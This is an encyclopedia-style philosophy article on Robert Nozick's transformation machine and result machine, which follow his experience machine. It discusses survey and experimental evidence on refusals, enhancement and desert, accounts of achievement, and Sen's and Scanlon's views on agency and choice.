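# Nozick's Transformation Machine and Result Machine

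## The experience machine and the passage that follows it

The transformation machine and the result machine are imaginary devices from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the American philosopher Robert Nozick argues for a minimal state. The transformation machine makes you whatever sort of person you would like to be, so long as you remain you. The result machine produces in the world any result you would produce, including your share in joint activities. Nozick discusses them in a few sentences and a footnote, near the end of a short section on the far more famous experience machine. He designed each to supply something the previous machine lacked.

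### The tank and three reasons to stay out of it

In the section *The Experience Machine*, Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can give you any experience you want by stimulating your brain. You seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes on your head. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, you don't know you are there. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and he answers two reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay behind and look after them, and a few moments of distress beforehand hardly count against a lifetime of bliss.

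Nozick expects you to refuse to plug in, and offers three reasons. One is that we want to do certain things, not merely to have the experience of doing them. He adds that sometimes we want the experience only because we first wanted to do the thing. He asks in a parenthesis why we should want to do it at all, but leaves the question open.

Another reason is that we want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick calls somebody who has floated in the tank for years an "indeterminate blob". He thinks there is no answer to whether this person is brave, kind or witty, and he calls plugging in a kind of suicide.

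The last reason is that the tank confines us to a reality no deeper than what people can construct, while many of us want to stay open to something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people quarrel so bitterly over psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality.

Philosophers took up the thought experiment mainly as an argument against hedonism, the view that a person's well-being (how well their life goes for them) depends only on pleasure and pain. If the argument works, it works equally well against experientialism, the broader view that well-being depends only on experiences, because the machine can supply any experience you like, not just pleasure.

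### Adding machines

After concluding that we would refuse the experience machine, Nozick proposes to go on imagining machines, each filling the gaps in the ones before. At each stage, he argues that the machines so far supply everything on a list of things that might matter to you, but you would still decline to use them, so the list leaves something out.

Nozick's list of what matters to people starts with experiences alone. The tank doesn't satisfy the wish to be a certain sort of person, so he adds the transformation machine, which can make people who they wish to be. He says that surely nobody would use it and then climb into the tank, so something must matter besides experiences and character. One possible explanation is that the experiences in the tank have nothing to do with the person having them. Nozick addresses this by limiting the tank to experiences that are possible for that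 sort of person, so that a coward, say, no longer gets a hero's adventures. He assumes people would still hold back. Perhaps they want to make a difference in the world, so he adds the result machine to satisfy that wish.

No machine in the sequence satisfies the desire for contact with a deeper reality. It is hard to see how one could, since people would have built it.

A refusal shows that the list is missing something but not what, so Nozick has to guess the missing item and design the next machine to test the guess. Even that inference holds only if people refuse because of what the machine lacks. If they refuse because machines unsettle them, or because they dislike drastic change, they would refuse every machine in the sequence, however much it offered, and Nozick would keep adding goods to the list that nobody cares about. The evidence about why people refuse the experience machine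 therefore bears on the two later machines as well.

### What Nozick wanted the argument for

In the book, the passage comes straight after a section called "Constraints and Animals", in a chapter on moral constraints and the state. The background question is what we may do to animals. Nozick closes by arguing that nobody can yet reasonably claim that felt experience alone limits what we may do to them, which would mean that an animal cannot be wronged by anything it does not feel. Somebody would first have to work out what matters to people besides their experiences, and show that it does not apply to animals too.

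This modest conclusion leaves open what animals or people have beyond their experiences. It only puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks experience settles the matter. Nozick prepares the reader for such conclusions in the preface, where he defends a place in philosophy for "open questions and problems, leads, side connections".

Readers who meet the machine in an anthology are likely to get a different impression. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) notes that anthologies of moral philosophy often offer it as their only argument against classical hedonism.

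Fred Feldman, a hedonist of a sort, returns to Nozick's text in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011). He describes the section as four paragraphs that look like a digression but have become perhaps the most widely discussed passage in the book. He points out that readers disagree about what it refutes. Some use it against utilitarianism, some against hedonism about well-being, some against every theory on which only mental states count, and some against psychological hedonism, the claim that people pursue only their own pleasure. Feldman has doubts about each version of the argument.

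The versions need different premises, and some have clear weaknesses. Utilitarianism tells people to produce the most well-being overall, which may well mean staying out of the tank even if pleasure is the only good. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, someone who stays outside can persuade two others to plug in, and two blissful lives add up to more than one. A refusal counts against psychological hedonism only if the person refusing believes that the machine will work as described. Many people apparently don't. The encyclopedia reports a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers in which about a third of those who refused seemed to be ignoring some stipulation of the story, such as that the machine works perfectly.

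Most philosophers have in mind the version of the argument against hedonism about well-being. Ben Bramble's survey article *The Experience Machine* (2016) quotes Feldman's verdict on that version: "Possibly an interesting argument; definitely not in the text." In the 1974 text, Nozick never mentions welfare, well-being or value. He writes about what matters to us, what we desire and what we would choose, all of which sounds like psychology. On Bramble's account, the alternatives Feldman considers are bad arguments. Bramble thinks it fairer to credit Nozick with the interesting one, partly because Nozick says outright in his later book, *The Examined Life* (1989), that the question is one of value.

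Feldman seems to be right, judging by the 1974 passage alone. The conclusion about animals requires no theory of well-being, only that something besides experience matters to people in a way that could limit how others may treat them. The two later machines belong to this looser inquiry into what matters to people. A reader who takes them as further arguments against hedonism will find them puzzling, since the first machine was supposed to have refuted it.

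### How much the refusal can bear

Most philosophers say they would refuse the tank. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which David Bourget and David Chalmers edited, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and included a question about whether they would enter. Of the 1,642 whose answers counted, 76.86% said no or leaned that way, 13.34% said yes or leaned that way, and 9.81% gave some other reply. In their *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers wonder whether they should have asked if it is rational to enter. They also left respondents to fill in the details of the machine, so the answers are predictions about a device that respondents may have pictured quite differently.

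Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question while he was a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and says there has been a mix-up. He tells you that your brain is in an experience machine and your entire life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

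De Brigard varied the real life that participants would return to if they left the machine. When it was life in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine, and 50% still did when it was life as a millionaire in Monaco. The participants were philosophy students, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the study for its small sample and sparse description of its methods.

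Any theory can explain the prison result. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students turned down a life that was both real and very pleasant. De Brigard's explanation is that people are averse to abandoning the life they have had so far, whether it is real or virtual. He draws on what psychologists call status quo bias, which Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, defines as an irrational preference for things to remain the same. If this bias explains the usual refusal, then people stay out of Nozick's tank because they happen to start outside it, and their refusal is little evidence about the value of reality. De Brigard still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which repeats the argument and adds risk aversion as a second possible explanation.

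There are two good reasons not to accept his conclusion in full. Leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, and Basil Smith has argued that a wish to keep one's existing relationships may account for the result. According to the abstract of *Experience machine experiments*, such a wish may reflect a sensible judgement about one's own good, in which case "bias" is the wrong word. Rach Cosker-Rowland (2017) gives the other reason in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Status quo bias still affects the reversed cases, but it now favours the machine, which has become the familiar option. And the drop from 87% to 50% is what one would expect from people who care about both pleasure and reality and will give up some of one for enough of the other.

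Later experiments tried to remove the effect of the starting point. Weijers asked 82 people about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences, and 54.5% said that the machine would be best for him. Only 16% of another 79 people would enter Nozick's original machine. But Weijers's stranger stood to gain a great deal of pleasure by choosing the machine. Cosker-Rowland rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that the form had no box for "equally good", which is the answer a hedonist should give. The objection has some force, but less than it appears to, because participants also explained their choices in writing and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

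Together, the results support the claim that most people give some weight to contact with reality, at least when doing so doesn't make them less happy, but that many will give it up for enough pleasure or to keep a life they know. This is much weaker than the flat refusal to plug in that Nozick took for granted, but it is enough for his conclusion about animals, which requires only that something besides experience matters.

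Hedonists can also grant that the refusal is sincere and stable but deny that it counts against them. Silverstein argues that when we say something matters to you, we can mean that you care about it or that your life goes better for having it, and that the refusal shows only the first. To separate the two, he imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone craves smoking for its own sake, gets no enjoyment from it, and turns down a cure. These people care about smoking even though it does them no good.

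He then explains where our attachment to reality comes from. Following the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he holds that desires grow stronger when acting on them brings happiness and weaker when it brings misery. A student may take up philosophy because it is enjoyable, then come to want it for itself and carry on even when the enjoyment stops. The desire for happiness alone tends to weaken, because people who aim only at happiness usually miss it, as Henry Sidgwick observed in the nineteenth century. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so we learn to want the truth. On his account, this habit is firm by the time we hear about the tank, so a hedonist should expect us to refuse it even though this is the one case where being deceived would make us happier.

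Bramble replies that Silverstein's account is missing a step. Silverstein explains how a person might come to want contact with reality, but he also needs to explain the judgement that life in the tank would not be best for someone, which people make about strangers as readily as about themselves. He does not show how a desire about one's own life leads to a view about what is good for someone else. Bramble adds that he finds the judgement highly intuitive but doubts that he has the desire at all. One person's report about his own mind cannot refute the theory, but Silverstein does need to supply the missing step.

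Silverstein's explanation also accounts only for the desire to stay in touch with reality. Nozick's result machine changes the actual world and need not deceive anyone. If people are reluctant to use it, a hedonist has to explain separately how they came to want to do things themselves. Silverstein's account could probably be extended to cover this desire, since doing things for oneself has usually led to happiness too.

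## A machine that makes you the person you want to be

Nozick rests his argument from the transformation machine on one prediction, that surely nobody would use the machine to become the person they wished to be "and thereupon plug into the experience machine".

Nozick expects people to refuse to use the transformation machine and then plug into the experience machine. Suppose a timid man wants to be brave and wants an exciting life. The transformation machine makes him brave, and the experience machine gives him the excitement. If character and experiences were all that mattered to him, he would have nothing left to want, yet Nozick thinks he would not plug in. The argument does not depend on whether the man would use the transformation machine and then go home, which Nozick doesn't discuss in the main text.

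Nozick limits the tank to experiences that are possible for the sort of person plugged in. This removes the crudest mismatch between the man's character and his adventures, but his courage still doesn't cause anything. He picked a daring rescue from the library, and he would have had the same rescue even if he had been about to lose his nerve that day. Someone who wants their experiences to come from their character can therefore still object. Nozick can accept this objection, because that person already wants something more than to have the experiences and to have the character.

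Nozick's earlier claim about the tank raises another problem. If a person who has floated there for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, then plugging in undoes the transformation, and the two machines together don't supply both goods. People might refuse them because they want to stay brave. The easiest fix is to drop the claim that the person is a blob. A brave woman is still brave when she is asleep, and presumably also in a tank. The transformation machine would still have a purpose, since the tank alone gives a timid man a hero's experiences but leaves him timid.

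### Staying yourself

Nozick does not explain what it takes to stay yourself. A father who loses his temper with his children most evenings might use the machine to become patient. He comes out with the same memories, family and jokes, but he shouts less. People make this change through therapy or a few years of practice, and nobody thinks they have died in the process.

He might instead ask to become a fearless polar explorer with no interest in family life. He would still remember his children being born, but the memory would no longer move him, and he would have dropped all his plans. If a person lasts as long as their living body and brain do, he would still be himself, and the machine may make the change. If survival requires continuity of memory, intention and character, whether he survives depends on how much has to carry over, and he is a borderline case. Even if he would survive,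 he has a good reason to refuse, because afterwards nobody would care about his children as he does now.

He could also get there in two hundred small steps, each as harmless as the first. If he remains the same person at every step, he is the same person at the end, however little he resembles the man he was at the start. Nozick's condition would then hardly restrict a machine that people could use repeatedly.

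Philosophers have raised a similar worry about the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bramble suspects that the machine might replace your consciousness with a different one, since you have to forget that you plugged in. Christopher Belshaw thinks that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, so the machine would have to alter the person's mind heavily to make the experience convincing. Using the transformation machine first would spare the experience machine from having to do this, but the transformation machine would then have to make the heavy alterations itself.

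The encyclopedia's answer is that the story assumes you survive. Nozick says outright that you survive the transformation machine. But readers often ignore what a story stipulates, and some who refuse this machine may do so because they think it would kill them.

### Pills instead of machines

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested Nozick's prediction that people would refuse the experience machine. They compared the machine with two less outlandish options, a pill that provides pleasant experiences and another that improves overall functioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% accepted the machine and 53% the experience pill.

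Unlike using the machine, taking a pill is familiar, and a person who takes the experience pill goes on living in the real world, only in a better mood. The encyclopedia concludes that the pill raises a different question, about whether feelings should suit the situation, and that the two rates are not comparable. That seems right if the aim is to measure how much people value reality. But the 24-point difference is still a reason to doubt that people refuse the machine because they would refuse anything artificial that makes life more pleasant.

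The functioning pill is closer to the transformation machine, because both change the person and leave them free to go out and do things. But functioning better mostly means doing better at what you already do, while Nozick's machine can make you kind or witty if you aren't. Someone might welcome more energy and sharper concentration but not want their sense of humour changed. People's willingness to take the functioning pill is therefore evidence about changes like the one to the father's temper. It is weak evidence about the polar explorer case, where people could also be influenced by a simple preference for the life they already have.

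### Is it cheating?

In a footnote on page 44, Nozick considers the transformation machine on its own and says some people wouldn't use it at all because it seems like cheating. He replies that using it once would not remove every challenge, since the new person would face new obstacles and could strive for something higher from a new starting point. He also asks whether that starting point is any less earned or deserved than the one we get from our genes and early upbringing.

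Cheating usually means breaking rules that other people keep, and it is hard to see what rule the patient father has broken. The objection makes more sense if it is about desert. In *Enhancement & Desert*, Thomas Douglas examines the view that people who succeed with the help of enhancements (biomedical interventions that raise a healthy person's abilities) generally deserve the rewards less than people who succeed without them. He cites an experiment by Nadira Faber and colleagues in which participants thought a success was less deserved when the person had taken a drug to boost cognition. Douglas considers three arguments for this view and concludes that each either shows only that enhancements reduce desert in special circumstances, or needs assumptions that make desert a much less interesting ground for objecting to enhancement.

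To give the view its best chance, Douglas compares the enhanced person with someone who started with the same ability and got the same result through more effort or training. Nozick compares the machine's user with someone who was lucky in their genes and childhood. His reply works well for his own comparison because neither person earned their starting point. But people who call the machine cheating probably have Douglas's comparison in mind. Nozick's footnote doesn't address Douglas's kind of case, such as a father who spent ten years learning to control his temper compared with one who spent an afternoon in a machine.

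In *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019) imagine two men who hate training and who both finish a marathon in 2 hours 58 minutes. One forces himself to train, while the other takes a drug that makes training less of a burden, and so trains more often and for longer. In their view, praise depends on how firmly and voluntarily a person commits to something valuable, how valuable it is, and how much the person sacrifices for it. Effort is only one kind of sacrifice, so the man on the drug deserves less praise if everything else is exactly equal, but not necessarily if he gives up other things for his running.

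By this standard the second father deserves less credit than the first for becoming patient, but he can earn as much for what he does with his patience. Nozick would probably agree. Maslen and colleagues quote a later passage from the same book in which he denies that the foundations of desert must themselves be "deserved, all the way down".

### The violinist and the physics student

In *Achievement and Enhancement* (2020), Lisa Forsberg and Anthony Skelton find in Nozick's footnote a version of the argument that we should not enhance ourselves because doing so threatens our achievements. The political philosopher Michael Sandel gives a better-known version, complaining that when a baseball player uses steroids, our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist.

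In this debate, an achievement consists of a process and a product. They can be separate, as when research on a disease leads to a cure, or the same, as in running a marathon. On the leading account, which the philosopher Gwen Bradford has developed in most detail, the process must be difficult and the person must competently cause the product. To cause it competently, and not by a lucky accident, you must have enough justified true beliefs, while you act, about how your activity brings it about.

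Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, but counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise, gently rolling a ball between your hands for long enough would be more difficult than an intense hour of ice hockey. She leaves open how much of this intense effort an achievement requires.

Her account has the awkward consequence, which she accepts, that playing Paganini's caprices was no achievement for the violinist Jascha Heifetz, because he could play them without effort. Hasko von Kriegstein avoids this by calling a task difficult if an adult of average abilities would probably fail at it. Sukaina Hirji drops difficulty and asks whether the activity tests the limits of a person's capacities, such as creativity or reason. Heifetz achieves something on both views. Maslen and colleagues would add that playing like this usually depends on effort made earlier, over years of practice.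 Someone the transformation machine had turned into a virtuoso overnight would not have made that effort.

Forsberg and Skelton distinguish a strong form of the argument, in which enhancement destroys an achievement or all its value, from a weak form, in which it only reduces the achievement or its value. They test the strong form with two examples. Nigel, a violinist who would normally have to work hard at the caprices, takes an enhancement and plays them as well and as effortlessly as Heifetz. They grant that this is no achievement on an account like Bradford's. Susan, an able but easily distracted physics student, takes a drug that helps her concentrate, keeps studying very hard, and becomes a physicist. She has clearly achieved something, so enhancement doesn't always destroy achievement.

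They concede that Susan might have achieved more without the drug, as the weak form implies. But running shoes, tutors and natural talent also reduce the effort a task takes, and hardly anyone considers them a threat to achievement. Enhanced people could also take on harder tasks that would take as much effort as the old ones did.

Both replies resemble what Nozick says in the footnote about inherited advantages and new obstacles. Forsberg and Skelton nevertheless present him as a source of the argument they reject, partly because they cut one of his sentences short. They quote him as saying that one would not "use the transformation machine to become as one would wish", but his sentence goes on to mention the experience machine. Without its second half, it seems to say that one would refuse to use the transformation machine even by itself, a view Nozick attributes only to some people and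 then argues against. This mistake does not affect their case against Sandel.

### Pressing the button whenever you like

Nozick himself worries about what would happen if people could use the machine as often as they liked. They could accomplish anything by pressing a button and turning into someone who can do it easily. He writes that there would be "no limits we need to strain against or try to transcend". He asks whether anything would be left to do, and wonders whether some theologians place God outside time because an all-powerful, all-knowing being could not fill its days.

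Forsberg and Skelton's replies don't help here. They reject the strong form because they doubt that every enhancement would let people do things with little or no effort. They say that if every case were like Nigel's, we might have to grant that enhancement undermines achievement. With unlimited use, every case can be like Nigel's. Moving on to harder tasks doesn't help either, because the button works for those too.

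Other accounts of achievement let the machine's users achieve only a little more. On von Kriegstein's account, the first person to own one would achieve a great deal by playing the caprices, since the average adult would still fail at them. That would change once everybody had a machine, because the average adult would then succeed. On Hirji's account, a task no longer tests people's limits if they can raise those limits before they begin.

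It doesn't follow that there would be nothing left to do. People cook easy meals for their friends and are glad to have done it. Some effort may also be worthless. In another of Forsberg and Skelton's examples, a man named Tony has a headache that makes it harder to write his paper, and they see no reason for him to refuse a painkiller just because the pain makes him try harder. They admit that readers disagree about this case. If they are right, the button would remove some difficulties that nobody should miss.

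People could also choose not to press the button. Climbers walk up mountains that have cable cars, and golfers use clubs when they could carry the ball to the hole. Nozick writes only of limits we *need* to strain against, which could include limits people choose to keep, and on Bradford's account the effort would still count. But the button's owner loses the kind of struggle in which there is no other way to get what one wants.

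Nozick also exaggerates when he says that we could accomplish anything, because the machine changes only the person who uses it. Two chess players who both use it cannot both win a game against each other. A man who makes himself as charming as he likes still has to approach the woman he loves, and she may prefer someone else.

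## A machine that produces your results for you

Nozick designed the result machine for people who also want to make a difference in the world, and he says it "produces in the world any result you would produce".

The result machine produces only the results you would have produced yourself. A man with no ear for prose who wants to write a masterpiece gets the dull book he would have written, and to get a better one he would first have to use the transformation machine. In joint activities, the machine adds what Nozick calls your "vector input", a contribution with a size and a direction, like a push. When four people push a stalled car, it moves according to the sum of their pushes, and the machine would supply yours. If you would have argued against a motion in a committee and lost, the machine makes sure your argument is heard, but the motion still passes.

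Nozick stops there, without predicting that we would refuse the result machine. He says that the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us", and suggests that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, actively and in contact with reality. He also wonders whether it is a mistake to keep looking for further functions that machines could not perform. He may have stopped because, for any function he named, somebody could imagine a machine that performed it.

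Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* and Agheli's *An Intentionalist Refutation of the Experience Machine Debate* both report that Nozick thinks we would turn down this machine too, though he doesn't say so himself. Philosophers seem to have written very little about it. It turns up mostly in teaching material, such as Oxford University Press's discussion questions on *The Experience Machine*, where students have to say what the two later machines are supposed to show. The most directly relevant arguments come from philosophers who were writing about something else.

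### A novelist in all three machines

A teaching page from the University of Notre Dame combines the three machines in one example. You turn yourself into a talented doctor, have the result machine produce a cure for the common cold, and then enjoy the experience of discovering it. Would you find as much value in this as in training as a doctor and finding the cure yourself?

A novel is a better example than a cure, because a cure is so useful that it is hard to think about anything else. Suppose a woman who has never written much wants to be a novelist and uses the machines one after another.

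| Machines she uses | What she has | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Mornings at the desk, a chapter that finally works, the last page | A writer's character and a book |
| Experience and transformation machines | The same experiences, and a writer's patience and eye for detail | A book |
| All three | The same again, and the novel she would have written is in the shops | She didn't write it |

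With all three machines she also has false beliefs about what she is doing, and she never meets her readers. Nozick's phrase about living ourselves, in contact with reality, covers both doing things oneself and being in contact with reality, and in the tank she does neither. Someone who feels that the woman's life has gone wrong therefore can't tell whether that is because she isn't acting herself or because she is cut off from reality.

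In a version without the tank, she lives at home, knows about the result machine, and tells her friends and her publisher how it works. Every night while she sleeps, the manuscript grows by four pages. She has as much contact with reality as anyone else. The only thing she lacks is having written the book herself. Nozick doesn't describe this version, but it is a cleaner test of whether it matters that we do things ourselves.

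Even in the tank, the novelist may have written the book, depending on how the experience machine works. In *The Examined Life*, Nozick says it seems that a person on the machine would not make any choices. Bramble answers that the machine could improve the options that seem open to you and leave the choosing to you, rather than play you a prerecorded life. If the novelist chooses every sentence in the tank and the result machine prints those sentences, she wrote the book and the machines only transcribed it. She failed to write it only if the machine worked out the sentences independently of her choices.

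### What you would have produced

Someone who leaves everything to the machine would produce nothing, so "what you would produce" has to mean what you would produce if you were acting for yourself. This is clear enough for an afternoon's work but harder to apply to a career. The novelist's second book would have depended on what she learned by writing the first, and perhaps on a painful review. To get the second book right, the machine has to work out how her life would have gone if she had written the first one herself. After twenty years, it is producing the work of someone whose history she doesn't share.

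The Notre Dame page avoids this by reading the machine as producing whatever would have resulted if you had really done what you experience yourself doing in the tank. But the results can then differ from the experiences. She could order glowing reviews from the library and enjoy them in the tank while the real critics pan the book.

Nozick's later work on free will raises a deeper difficulty. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he explores the view that our reasons have no precise weights until we give them weights by deciding. If the history of the world were replayed up to that moment, we might decide differently. If this view is right, there is often no fact about how the novelist would have ended her book until she ends it. The machine would have to determine the ending some other way, perhaps at random, so the ending would not be hers, and the machine would be living her life for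 her in a fairly literal sense.

Nozick doesn't make this connection, and he later gave up the view because, according to Harvard University's course handout *Meeting 7* (2019), he doubted he could show that such decisions were not arbitrary. If earlier causes fix all our choices instead, the machine could in principle work out the ending. But it might have to simulate the novelist in such detail that somebody would still be writing the book.

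### Results that contain your own act

Nozick says that the machine produces *any* result you would produce, which can't be quite right. Suppose you have hurt your sister. A machine can deliver the words you would have said to her, but you still won't have apologized. If you promised to visit your father on Sunday, it can make sure he has company and a hot lunch, but you will still have broken your promise.

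Even if the machine could march you to your father's door, that wouldn't help, as an example in Keleher's *Sen and Nussbaum* (2014) shows. Armed supporters of a candidate force a woman to vote for the person she was going to vote for anyway. She gets the vote she wanted, but according to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose view Keleher is explaining, she has not acted as an agent.

The machine can therefore supply only results that we can describe without saying that the person did something. It can produce a novel, for example, but it can't make it true that the person wrote one. This makes Nozick's remark that machines cannot live for us true more or less by definition, because a person hasn't done what the machine did for them. But that definition doesn't show that anyone should care about doing things themselves.

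The apology gives a better reason to care. Your sister would probably not be satisfied with a machine's apology, even if she knew that you would have said every word of it, because she wanted you to face her and say it. But the reader of a thriller may not mind who wrote it. How much is lost when the machine takes over seems to depend on how much people wanted you to do the thing yourself.

### Having a hand in it

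Sen's distinction between two kinds of agency success helps to name the loss. As Keleher explains it, a person has "realized agency success" whenever her goals come about, whether or not she contributed, and "instrumental agency success" only if she played some part. A person might want the violence to end in two countries and work on the peace process in one of them. If peace comes to both, she has realized success in both but instrumental success only in the country where she worked.

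Keleher thinks Sen is wrong to count the mere realization of a goal as agency. If Alex wants a chocolate cake and Bailey happens to bake one after picking up the wrong mix, Alex gets her cake, but not through any power of her own. That seems right. The result machine, however, produces the novel because the novelist would have written it, whereas Bailey bakes the chocolate cake by accident.

Sen calls this "effective freedom". We have it when other people operate the controls in line with what we would choose, and because we would choose it. Keleher's example is carrying out a dead man's will. The comparison is grim for anyone tempted by the result machine, because the man does nothing while his intentions still shape the world.

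Effective freedom is often all we want. For example, we would lose nothing worth keeping if a result machine handled our post. Keleher points out that she would be no better off if she had to decide which van collected each of her letters and which airport the letter went through. Sen warns that piling up trivial options can deprive people of a peaceful life.

"Some part" is also a very weak requirement. The novelist who switches on the machine has played some part in producing the book, so strictly speaking she has instrumental success too. Her loss is a matter of degree, since hardly anything in the book depended on choices she actually made or work she did. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, reports another of Sen's contrasts, between an agent, who acts and brings about change, and a patient, whom others act upon for the patient's benefit. Except when she flips the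 switch, the novelist is closer to the patient.

Sen's distinctions describe what she lacks without explaining why she should want it. T. M. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1986) gives three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on your own choice. First, your choice is a good predictor of what you will like, which is why you order your own dinner. It predicts less well in a restaurant where the food is unfamiliar, and there you may do better to let a friend order. Second, choosing can have "demonstrative" value. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would choose one she liked better, because the present then reflects his feelings and his thoughts about the occasion. Third, choosing can have "symbolic" value. Where people normally choose for themselves, not being allowed to choose suggests that you aren't competent.

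The result machine largely preserves the predictive value, because it gives you what you would have produced anyway, and the symbolic value, because nobody who uses it freely need feel insulted. The demonstrative value is harder to keep. If the machine delivers exactly the present Scanlon would have picked, the present still shows his taste and what he remembers about his wife. But he also wanted it to show that he was willing to spend time on it, and since he didn't spend any, it can show at most that he would have done so.

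Scanlon similarly wants to write his own lectures, even though a talented graduate student might write them better, because he wants them to be "produced by and reflect" his own powers of analysis. The machine's lectures would reflect his powers without being produced by them. His account also explains why people would mind the machine much more in some cases than in others, since most of us don't care whether the route our letters take reflects us.

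### Where Nozick took the idea

Nozick remarks in 1974 that the idea of living ourselves connects with free will and with causal accounts of knowledge, but he doesn't develop the connection. The obvious place to look for it is the chapter on free will in *Philosophical Explanations*. Nozick worries there that if our acts come from causes before our birth, or from chance, then we are only an arena in which things happen, rather than "valuable originators of action." He says at the start of the chapter that punishment and responsibility are not his main interest. The user of the result machine is not even an arena, because the results happen outside her.

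Nozick uses "originative value" for the value something has because of the new value it brings into the world, as the Harvard University handout explains. This is probably his best term for what the novelist lacks. The machine took everything in the book from her character and talents, but that doesn't mean she wrote it, just as Mozart didn't write a pastiche that takes its style from him. However, Nozick also thinks our acts have no originative value if determinism is true, a step the handout questions. If he is right and determinism is true, even a novelist who writes her own book has no originative value to lose.

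The link with knowledge is less helpful than Nozick may have hoped. On a causal account, you know it is raining only if the rain causes your belief in the right way. By 1981 he had an account on which knowledge is belief that "tracks" the truth, meaning that you believe something true, you wouldn't believe it if it were false, and you would if it were true. He then asks whether actions could track rightness too. Roughly, your action tracks rightness if it is right, you wouldn't do it if it were impermissible, and you would if it were required. You could meet these conditions even if earlier causes determined what you did.

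But the machine's results do track its user. If the novelist had been the kind of writer who kills off her hero, the machine would have killed him off. If we wanted only for the world to track us, the machine would be enough. But its user fails the simplest condition on the list, that she does the act. Nozick himself came to think that tracking value was something we might be happy to have, "but not free will".

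In *The Examined Life*, Nozick says more directly that we want certain kinds of contact with reality, including altering it and "creating new actuality ourselves". He says we also want our own free choosing to be actual. The result machine creates new actuality for us, so we don't create it ourselves.

He also says there that he has no objection to limited use of the experience machine. It might teach you something, or change you in a way that helped your actual life later, and its pleasures could be quite acceptable in small doses. He doesn't say the same of the result machine, but the point extends to it naturally. In 1974 he was disturbed by the idea of machines living our lives, and a machine that fills in a tax return doesn't do that. But a machine that did enough of these tasks for you could end up living your life, and he offers no way to tell when that has happened.

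The blog post *Nozick's Experience Machine: Not Broken* points to a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a few pages after Nozick describes the machines, where he writes that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them in accordance with "some overall plan". By that standard, a novelist who lets the machine answer her letters so that she can write is still shaping her life. One who lets it write the novels may be too, if writing was never central to her plan. She is no longer shaping her life if she also leaves the plan to the machine.

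### If the result is a cure

Suppose a researcher would discover a cure for a fatal disease after twenty years in the laboratory, and the machine can deliver it tomorrow. (Nozick doesn't say how quickly it works.) If she refuses because she wants to find the cure herself, that looks worse than self-indulgent, since people will die in the meantime.

She should obviously use the machine, because the patients' lives matter more than her part in the discovery. She may still lose something, just as someone who rightly gives up a career to look after a sick parent loses something. Nozick's 1974 conclusion requires only that acting oneself matters to people, not that it outweighs everything else.

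A critic could object that if the researcher really cares about the patients, she should be just as pleased if a rival finds the cure first. There is a good deal of truth in this, and it suggests that doing the work oneself matters less when the whole point of a project is what other people get out of it. But this isn't true of every project. Most people would not admire a father as selfless if he were just as pleased for a machine to bring up his children, provided they turned out the same.

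### If the feeling of accomplishment is enough

Richard Kraut (2017) would deny that the novelist in the tank has lost anything that makes her life go well. In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, he defends experientialism, so he thinks you benefit from a sense of accomplishment, not from the accomplishment itself. He starts from Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept through life. He takes this to show that virtue is good for you because of what it is like to live virtuously, and he says the same of knowledge, love and accomplishment.

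His main argument against Nozick comes from art. Someone in the tank who seems to hear Bach's sonatas for solo violin gets as much from them as someone in a concert hall, even though no violin is playing. Someone who spends their life absorbed in novels also leaves the world unchanged and is occupied with people who don't exist, but only a philistine would call that life worthless.

Kraut may well be right about the music, but listening and reading are ways of taking something in, and the result machine raises a question about making things. A listener in the tank hears the sonatas she wants to hear, whereas the novelist wants to have written a book and hasn't. The example of the sleeper doesn't remove this difference. It shows that accomplishments may do you little good without any experience, but they could still add something to the experience when you have both. Aristotle's own correction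 was that happiness lies in virtuous *activity*, and a man who only dreams of being brave isn't doing anything brave.

Without the tank, Kraut can agree with Nozick that the novelist is missing something. She knows that the machine writes her books, so she has no sense of accomplishment, or shouldn't have one. Kraut and Nozick disagree only about whether a convincing illusion would make up for what she is missing. Kraut also says that even if some goods are not experiences, they might be so minor that enough good experience outweighs any amount of them. If so, the novelist's loss would be real but hardly worth worrying about.

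### If we simply want to do it ourselves

A desire theorist, who thinks a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want, has a simpler explanation. The novelist wants to write her book herself, and the machine frustrates that desire. Nobody wants to sort their own post, so nothing is lost when a machine does it. This explanation fits the variety in people's attitudes well.

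Nozick rejects the explanation in *The Examined Life*. He says the connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. Bramble concludes that the experience machine threatens desire theories as well as hedonism. He argues that when we meet one of the rare people who would happily plug in for life, we tend to think they are making a mistake, and not just about their own preferences, instead of concluding that the tank would be best for them.

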